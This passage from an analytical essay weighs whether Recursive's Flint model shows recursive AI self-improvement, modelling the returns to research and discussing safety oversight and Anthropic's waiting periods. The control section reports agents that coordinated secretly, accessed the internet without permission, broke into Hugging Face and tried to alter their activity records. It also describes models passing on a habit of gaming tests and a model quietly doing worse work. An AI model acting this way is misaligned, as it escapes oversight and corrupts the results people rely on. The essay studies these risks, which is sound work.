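Even then, Recursive would need at least three versions of the Eureka Machine to tell whether the gains were growing, because it would need two gains to compare. Recursive would also have to rule out other explanations. If the next model took two months instead of four, the cause might be the extra computers from Amazon, new employees or a stronger language model from another company. To isolate the system's own improvement, Recursive could give the old and new versions the same tasks, language model and computing budget.

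Chance would make the comparison expensive. The only way to score a research system is by the models or programs it produces, and those vary from one attempt to the next. If the scores have a standard deviation of s and each version makes n attempts, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is:

s√(2/n)

Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 2 points and the new version is really 1 point better. With four attempts per version, the standard error of the difference is 1.4 points, larger than the gain. Reducing it to 0.5 points takes 32 attempts per version. Recursive could do this with small training tasks, but it couldn't build 64 models like Flint.

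Developers of other systems have run into the same difficulty. Noqta reports on AIDE², Weco's system for automating improvements to the harness around an AI model. Its developers have shown that AI can do useful work on a harness, which engineers often spend months adjusting by hand, but they haven't shown that better improvers go on to build better improvers. The loops inside the system also compound measurement noise.

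### Four earlier cases

Computing has older examples of systems that work on themselves, and they show how far a process can get without meeting all four conditions.

A compiler is a program that translates the code people write into instructions a processor can run. Programmers often write a compiler in the same language it translates, so it can compile itself. If they add a method for producing faster programs, the old compiler first translates the new one. The new compiler then produces faster programs but still runs slowly, because the old compiler built it. When it translates its own code, it becomes faster too. Repeating the step changes nothing. Developers of GCC, a widely used free compiler, check it by compiling it three times and comparing the last two versions, which should match. The compiler improves itself, but only once, and people did all the research.

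In 2017 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le, then at Google, published a system that searched for neural network designs. A small network called the controller proposed a design, and the system trained that design, measured its accuracy and used the result to train the controller. The controller's proposals improved as the search went on, but it could choose only from options that Zoph and Le had set out. One search found a new building block for networks that process sequences. The controller was itself a network of that kind, but Zoph and Le did not replace its older block with the new one.

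AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, went further. Google's Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores them, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. AlphaEvolve made one kernel used in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%, so the kernel must have taken up only about a twentieth of that time. This sped up the training of the models that AlphaEvolve itself uses, but did not make them more capable. Google DeepMind described such gains as moderate and said that each turn of the loop took months.

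The Darwin Gödel Machine is the closest of these cases to self-improvement in the strict sense. The system starts with one coding agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each round, an agent from the archive studies its own failures and rewrites its own code. The new agent then attempts a set of programming tasks and joins the archive if it still works. One useful change let an agent view selected lines of a file instead of the whole file.

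Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on the bug-fixing benchmark SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%. When the team had the original agent do all the rewriting, the agents improved less. This is good evidence that the later agents were better at improving agents, as well as at fixing bugs. But the language model inside them never changed, and neither did the rules people had set for choosing which agents to build on. The rising score also didn't show that the gains were getting larger.

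| Case | AI does the research | The result improves the researcher | The cycle repeats | The gains grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-compiling compiler | No | Yes, its speed | Yes, but to no effect after the first time | No |
| Architecture search, 2017 | Partly, within set options | Only by training the controller on scores | Only within one search | Not shown |
| AlphaEvolve | Partly, on problems people choose | Yes, slightly | Slowly | Not shown |
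| Darwin Gödel Machine | Largely, within fixed rules | Yes, except its language model | Yes | Not shown |
| Flint | Partly | Not shown | Not yet | Too early to tell |

Flint is a far larger engineering project and a far more useful product than the Darwin Gödel Machine, but it is a weaker example of self-improvement.

### Three readings of Flint

Recursive calls Flint a starting point because the Eureka Machine contributed to many parts of it, from data to kernels. If the system can do this for a laptop model, it could in principle do the same for the model that plans the system's own experiments. Recursive could then use its existing research process to have the system improve itself.

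That next project would be much harder. A model good enough to direct research would probably be far bigger than Flint, so each trial would take longer and cost more. The Eureka Machine's success with laptop kernels is therefore a poor guide to how well it would improve the model it depends on.

A sceptic could describe Flint as ordinary automated tuning labelled "recursive self-improvement". The search for its design varied the number and width of the experts, much as Zoph and Le's controller varied the parts of a network, and it ended with a combination of known components. Recursive also had a commercial reason to prefer the grander label. *RSI Is the New AGI*, which DeepLearning.AI published before Flint came out, quotes the analyst Michael Spencer as saying that the latest huge seed rounds had gone to startups focused on self-improvement. In the same article, the Wharton professor Ethan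 Mollick sees both "some marketing" and sincere belief in Anthropic's report on the subject. Neither was talking about Flint, but their remarks fit Recursive, which raised $650 million before it had a product.

The financial motive is a good reason to demand evidence, but we can't infer from it what the system did. The comparison with 2017 also leaves out the fact that Zoph and Le's controller could only pick from a list, whereas the Eureka Machine wrote the megakernel that runs Flint on Apple chips. A system that writes programs that complex could also rewrite parts of its own software, which the controller couldn't do. A sceptic might answer that this ability comes from the language models inside the Eureka Machine. If another company made them, Recursive has shown that it can use a model that programs well, but not yet that it can build a better one.

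Between these views, some people see a real but early step. Constantin calls Flint Recursive's first step toward self-improving superintelligence, and OpenAI has reported "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in current systems, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in October 2025 that the field didn't yet have self-improving AI but had reached "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy", as Scientific American reported. Companies hand research over to AI one task at a time, so AI could gradually take over the whole process of improving itself, and anyone who waited for a fully autonomous system before taking the idea seriously would notice late.

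Clark's description fits Flint only loosely. The Eureka Machine improved parts of an AI, but Flint isn't known to be the next version of anything inside the Eureka Machine. A company that hands more tasks to AI also won't necessarily hand over the decisions. Spreadsheets took over most of an accountant's arithmetic decades ago, but accountants still decide which companies to audit. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that many observers see a similar gap between agents that carry out engineers' requests and agents that manage the whole effort. One of the doubters it quotes, Arun Rao of UCLA, expected "a longer journey than Anthropic expects".

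The early-step reading is the most reasonable of the three, but it is partly a prediction. It will prove right if Recursive builds its next model with a Eureka Machine that runs on a descendant of Flint, or on software from the Flint project, and that machine does better research than the old one with the same computing budget. If the machine improves only because another company has released a stronger language model, then Flint was a good product of automated research but did not improve the system that built it.

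## Whether such a loop would speed up, and whether people could control it

Even if Recursive builds a Eureka Machine that improves itself, the gains could shrink from one round to the next. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so a better research system also faces harder problems. Economists have a simple model for working out which effect is stronger.

### A model of self-improving software

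Let S be the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work a fixed set of chips can do with the best programs available. If a new training method produces an equally good model with half the computing, S has doubled. Let R be all the research effort that has gone into the software so far. The model assumes that

S = R^r

The exponent r is called the returns to research. If r is 1, doubling the total research doubles the software. If r is 0.5, doubling the software takes four times the total research. In general, doubling S means multiplying R by 2^(1/r).

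Now let AI do all the research, on the same chips throughout. Software that is twice as good can run twice as many AI researchers, so they supply effort in proportion to S. Each doubling of S needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before, but the researchers supply it twice as fast. Therefore:

time for the next doubling / time for the last one = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1 − r)/r)

When r is 1.5, this ratio is 0.79 and progress speeds up. When r is 0.7, it is 1.35 and progress slows down. If the first doubling takes a year, the next few take this many months:

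| Doubling | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 16.2 | 12 | 9.5 |
| Third | 21.7 | 12 | 7.6 |
| Fourth | 29.3 | 12 | 6.0 |
| Fifth | 39.4 | 12 | 4.8 |
| Total | 118 | 60 | 40 |

Software becomes 32 times as good in all three cases, but this takes nearly ten years in one and just over three in another.

The times in the last column shrink so quickly that even infinitely many doublings would take less than five years. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. The usual view is that the model would stop matching reality earlier, perhaps after software had improved enormously.

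Ord argues that the loop would be limited by its generation time, the time needed to go round it once. With r at 1.5, the sixteenth doubling would take 11 days, but training a leading model can take three months or more. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, progress never becomes infinite, however much each round gains, though it could still be faster than exponential. Developers can shorten a round by redoing only the later training, as Recursive did for Flint 1.1, but it is unclear how much time such shortcuts can save.

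### Estimates of r

The best-known estimates come from the research group Epoch AI. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) compared research effort, measured by the number of published papers, with how quickly the computing needed for training fell in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90% range for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, but the other two ranges extend below 1, one to 0.38.

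*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, an analysis from the research group Forethought, gives a median estimate of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. It puts the chance that progress would keep accelerating, at least at first, at about 60%. In the simple model above, the next doubling would take almost three times as long as the last one if the value were 0.4, and 60% as long if it were 3.6.

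In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) worked out what Epoch's figures would mean if AI took over all AI research. They averaged the central estimates and assumed the first doubling would take 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace. Progress would then become ten times as fast in about 17 months, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take five weeks.

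Their version of the model has a separate exponent for how much more gets done when more researchers work at the same time. Ord notes that economists usually assume this exponent is at most 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work. Chan and colleagues used an average of 1.40, which implies that twice as many researchers get 2.6 times as much done. That seems optimistic. With the exponent at 1 and r unchanged, the tenfold speedup would take about 23 months instead of 17, so this assumption matters much less than whether r is above 1.

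The data behind r are poor. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* notes that frequent measurements of software research are rare. Counting papers in one field also misses ideas that come from other fields. For example, language models use a component called residual connections, which owes a lot to work on computer vision.

Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method, based on OpenAI's spending on computing and its staff numbers. Software efficiency grew at a rate of about 1.1 a year, computing at 1.3 and staff at 0.85. They gave computing about two-thirds of the weight. If staff get the remaining third, the result is:

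r ≈ 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

So a method that looks equally reasonable gives a figure slightly below the threshold. Chan and colleagues list errors in both directions. Computing power grew quickly during the years the estimates cover, so researchers may be getting credit for gains that came from more chips, which would make r too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which would make r too low.

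Recent speedups at AI companies don't settle the question either. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In response, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that simple extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. But progress can double in speed once, when AI starts helping, and then slow down because r is below 1. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but a year is too short to show what happens after several rounds.

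In a July note for METR (2026), two economists who had helped write a longer paper on the subject said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They were least certain about how much a more capable model would speed up the discovery of better methods.

### More researchers, the same number of chips

The simple model assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research, but researchers also need chips for their experiments. In a laboratory where 100 researchers share 1,000 graphics chips, each has ten. If AI raises the number of researchers to 1,000 and the company can't get more chips, each has only one.

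Perhaps this hardly matters, because the researchers can spend more time thinking and run only the most promising experiments. Or perhaps nobody can tell a good idea from a bad one without a large trial, in which case the 900 new researchers wait in a queue. Economists call labour and computing substitutes in the first case and complements in the second. Using Ho and Whitfill's weights, total research would grow as follows:

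| Assumption | 10 times as many researchers | 100 times as many |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 4 times as much research | 34 times |
| An intermediate case | 2.2 times | 4.6 times |
| Perfect complements | No change | No change |

In the intermediate case, research output is proportional to labour^(1/3) × computing^(2/3). Doubling software still doubles the number of AI researchers, but it multiplies their output by only 2^(1/3), a 26% increase. Progress would speed up only if r were above 3. Even at Epoch's highest central estimate of 1.9, each doubling would take 14% longer than the last. Ho and Whitfill express the same result by dividing their estimates by three, which puts them all below 1.

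Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure which case is closer to the truth and got opposite answers from two models. Labour and computing are strong substitutes in their baseline model but almost perfect complements in the other, which allows for experiments growing along with the largest AI models. They caution that their data on computing and wages were limited.

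The dispute is largely about how big an experiment has to be. A company might have enough chips for 100 trials, each using 1% of the computing in its largest training run. If better software halves the computing needed for a given result, the company can run 200 of the same trials. But it will probably also use the better software to train a stronger flagship model. If trial models must improve as much as the flagship to predict how it will behave, each trial will need as much computing as before, and the company can again run only 100.

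Researchers can already predict some results of large runs from very small ones, and AI might find better ways to do this. TasteVal found that models are getting more efficient at choosing experiments, which is mildly encouraging, though only for small trials.

### What Flint adds to the dispute

Models like Flint take relatively little compute to experiment on, and because they must fit in a laptop's memory, Recursive's trials needn't keep getting larger. If Recursive's software becomes twice as efficient, the company can run about twice as many trials of a 40-billion-parameter model. A company that makes laptop models could therefore run short of chips much later than one that tries to build the most capable model in the world. This advantage may not extend to the larger language models that the Eureka Machine probably needs.

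Flint also shows that some gains run out. On an M4 Pro laptop it generates 131 tokens per second, and memory bandwidth limits it to about 194, so perfect kernels could make it at most about 48% faster. Going beyond that would require a different kind of improvement, such as a model that reads fewer parameters per token.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes AI that does the same work more cheaply from AI that can do new kinds of work. This matters because research tasks depend on one another. If tasks that only people can do take up 20% of a team's time, even free and instant AI for everything else makes the team at most five times as fast. To go faster, the team needs AI that can do some of that 20%. Much of what is known about the Eureka Machine's work on Flint concerns speed and memory, so it is evidence about cheaper AI more than about AI that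 can take over new tasks from people.

One release can't give an estimate of r, because r compares two levels of software. With a second model, the calculation would be short:

r = log(S₂ / S₁) / log(R₂ / R₁)

Suppose Recursive had put a total of 10 units of research into its methods by the time it released Flint, and 25 by the time it released its next model. If the new methods can match Flint's coding ability with a third of the computing used to train Flint, r is log 3 / log 2.5, or 1.2. If they need half the computing, r is 0.76. A moderate error in measuring efficiency would therefore reverse the conclusion about whether the loop would speed up.

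Recursive also built on public research. If this was worth another 10 units, the total rises from 20 to 35 and r is 1.96 in the first case. The answer could depend more on how much outside work someone decides to count than on anything the Eureka Machine did.

For each new model, Recursive would need to publish how much computing it took to train the model to a fixed score on a test the company hadn't used during development. It would also need to report its research effort in three parts: people's hours, computing for experiments, and computing to run the AI systems doing the research. Chan and colleagues want AI companies to disclose this split. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) adds the time each generation takes and whether the gains carry over to other kinds of work. It also warns that improvement over a few generations doesn't show that acceleration will last.

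An automated research system makes one of these measurements easier. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets to see how much their results depend on chips. This is slow with people, whose differences in skill also affect the results. Recursive could run identical copies of the Eureka Machine on the same small training problem, giving some ten times as many chips as others. It could then vary the number of AI researchers while keeping the chips fixed. This would cost far less than building another Flint and would address the biggest disagreement about r.

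### How people could lose control

People's ability to check AI research depends partly on having time to look at it. Suppose each round of self-improvement takes four months and doubles the software, and a proper safety review takes one month. If r is 1.5, then after six more doublings a round takes only one month, as long as the review. The company then has to slow the research down, review less, or have AI do the review.

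Chan and colleagues argue that people could lose their expertise as well as their time. Engineers who no longer design training methods may struggle to spot a bad one. A flaw could then pass from one model to the next. For instance, a system that had learned to value passing tests over correct code might choose training examples that teach its successor the same habit, and the successor would then choose the examples for the model after it. Ord raises the worse possibility that an AI with harmful goals deliberately corrupts every model after it.

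There is already evidence that agents can get round the controls people rely on. OpenAI ran about 1,200 agents on security tests in 2026 and intended to keep them isolated from one another. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, the site where Recursive later published Flint. They also tried to alter the records of what they had done. These agents weren't building their own successors, but people supervising a self-improving system would depend on the same kinds of barriers and records.

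AI could also help with safety research, and in digital fields such as computer security, defences might keep up. Slower progress would help too, but it wouldn't be enough. If r were 0.7 and nobody understood the changes the system made to itself, people would still be losing control, but more slowly.

Flint poses little danger, since it has no known role in improving the Eureka Machine. The concern is the more autonomous system that Recursive wants to build next.

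### Recursive's approach to safety

In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, the company's co-founder Clune writes that he has lost sleep over the danger, but he gives three reasons for building the technology anyway. He thinks the benefits, such as cures for diseases, will probably outweigh the harm. He believes somebody will build self-improving AI in any case, so people who care about safety should take part. He also expects the same techniques to make AI safer.

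His examples of the third point are research projects he worked on with colleagues. Rainbow Teaming uses AI to write many different prompts designed to make a model misbehave. Automated Capability Discovery uses a model to look for surprising abilities and weaknesses, which developers can then fix. Such tools suit a fast research process because they can test each new version without waiting for people to think of tests. But they can miss a problem that the testing model shares with the model it tests, and finding a weakness doesn't guarantee that a company will delay a release to fix it.

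Clune writes that Recursive will "prioritize safety and alignment as we proceed" and expand this work as needed. His essay doesn't set a level of capability at which the company would stop, or commit it to outside review. Recursive, which has a strong interest in continuing, would therefore decide how much of this work is needed.

Even if self-improving AI is inevitable, as Clune claims, another well-funded company working on it could make it arrive sooner and leave less time for safety research. His argument works only if Recursive's contribution to safety outweighs the harm from speeding up the technology, and the company hasn't published evidence on either effect.

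Clune also signed the paper by Chan and colleagues, under his university affiliation. The paper proposes that policymakers consider requiring companies to report how much of their research is done by AI, how they supervise the AI and what goes wrong. Without waiting for a law, Recursive could start by publishing the AI's share of the work on Flint.

### Anthropic's limits and its waiting period

Anthropic tried two ways of slowing self-improvement in 2026. The first restricted its customers. In June the company disclosed that it had made Claude less effective at helping develop leading language models, including work on training software and chip design. Willison (2026) pointed out that users wouldn't be told when this happened. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, but walked the policy back after an outcry from researchers.

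Secrecy was a serious flaw for anyone who used Claude in automated research. If Claude tests a new training method and the result is poor, the researcher needs to know whether the method was bad or Claude deliberately did bad work. Otherwise a research system could wrongly record that a good method failed and avoid it in every later project. An open refusal would slow the work without corrupting the results.

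The second attempt restricted Anthropic itself. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress so that safety work could keep up. By the end of November, Anthropic had said that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). The company then announced that it would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at improving future models.

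In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also proposed a legal speed limit to prevent AI from building its successors without human involvement or understanding. He suggested an initial wait of 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference between that wait and Anthropic's 14 days to pressure to keep up with rivals and satisfy investors.

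Ord's work on generation time helps explain why even a short wait could matter. A 14-day wait adds only 4% to a round that takes a year, but doubles one that takes two weeks. A fixed wait therefore slows the loop most when it is running fastest, and it sets a minimum generation time.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project have estimated the size of the effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median delays, assuming that the company keeps the wait in place throughout the acceleration:

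| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland supports waiting periods but thinks these delays are far too short. He wants companies to pause AI research while governments negotiate an international slowdown, but Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable.

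Anthropic's rule would do little to restrain a company like Recursive. Flint doesn't advance the frontier, so it wouldn't trigger a wait. The Eureka Machine could also improve without a new language model, through better software or a larger store of findings, and a rule about new models wouldn't cover those changes.

### Whether openness makes the process safer

Some people think the greater danger is that a few companies will keep self-improving AI to themselves. Jeremy Howard, whom Willison quotes, argued in June that if the leading laboratory wants to slow progress, it should stop using its best model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. He said the frontier by definition wouldn't advance, but a rival could use the model to build a better one. His rule would spread power more widely, but it could keep several companies racing. Howard would rather open up self-improvement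 than slow it down.

Flint supports part of the case for openness, because anyone can use it and outsiders can test both the model and the programs behind the June results. If Flint turns out to have a harmful flaw, Recursive can't recall the copies people have downloaded, but the risk is modest for a model of this ability.

The argument is much weaker for the Eureka Machine, the part that might become hard to control, because Recursive hasn't published it. Releasing the whole system would let more people study it, but it would also let anyone with enough chips run it without safety reviews or waiting periods.

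Outside inspectors could examine the system without that risk. Chan and colleagues suggest placing independent auditors inside some AI companies, and METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic were a limited version of this. At Recursive, an auditor could read the Eureka Machine's experiment logs, check who approved each large training run and find out whether engineers can stop the system partway through.
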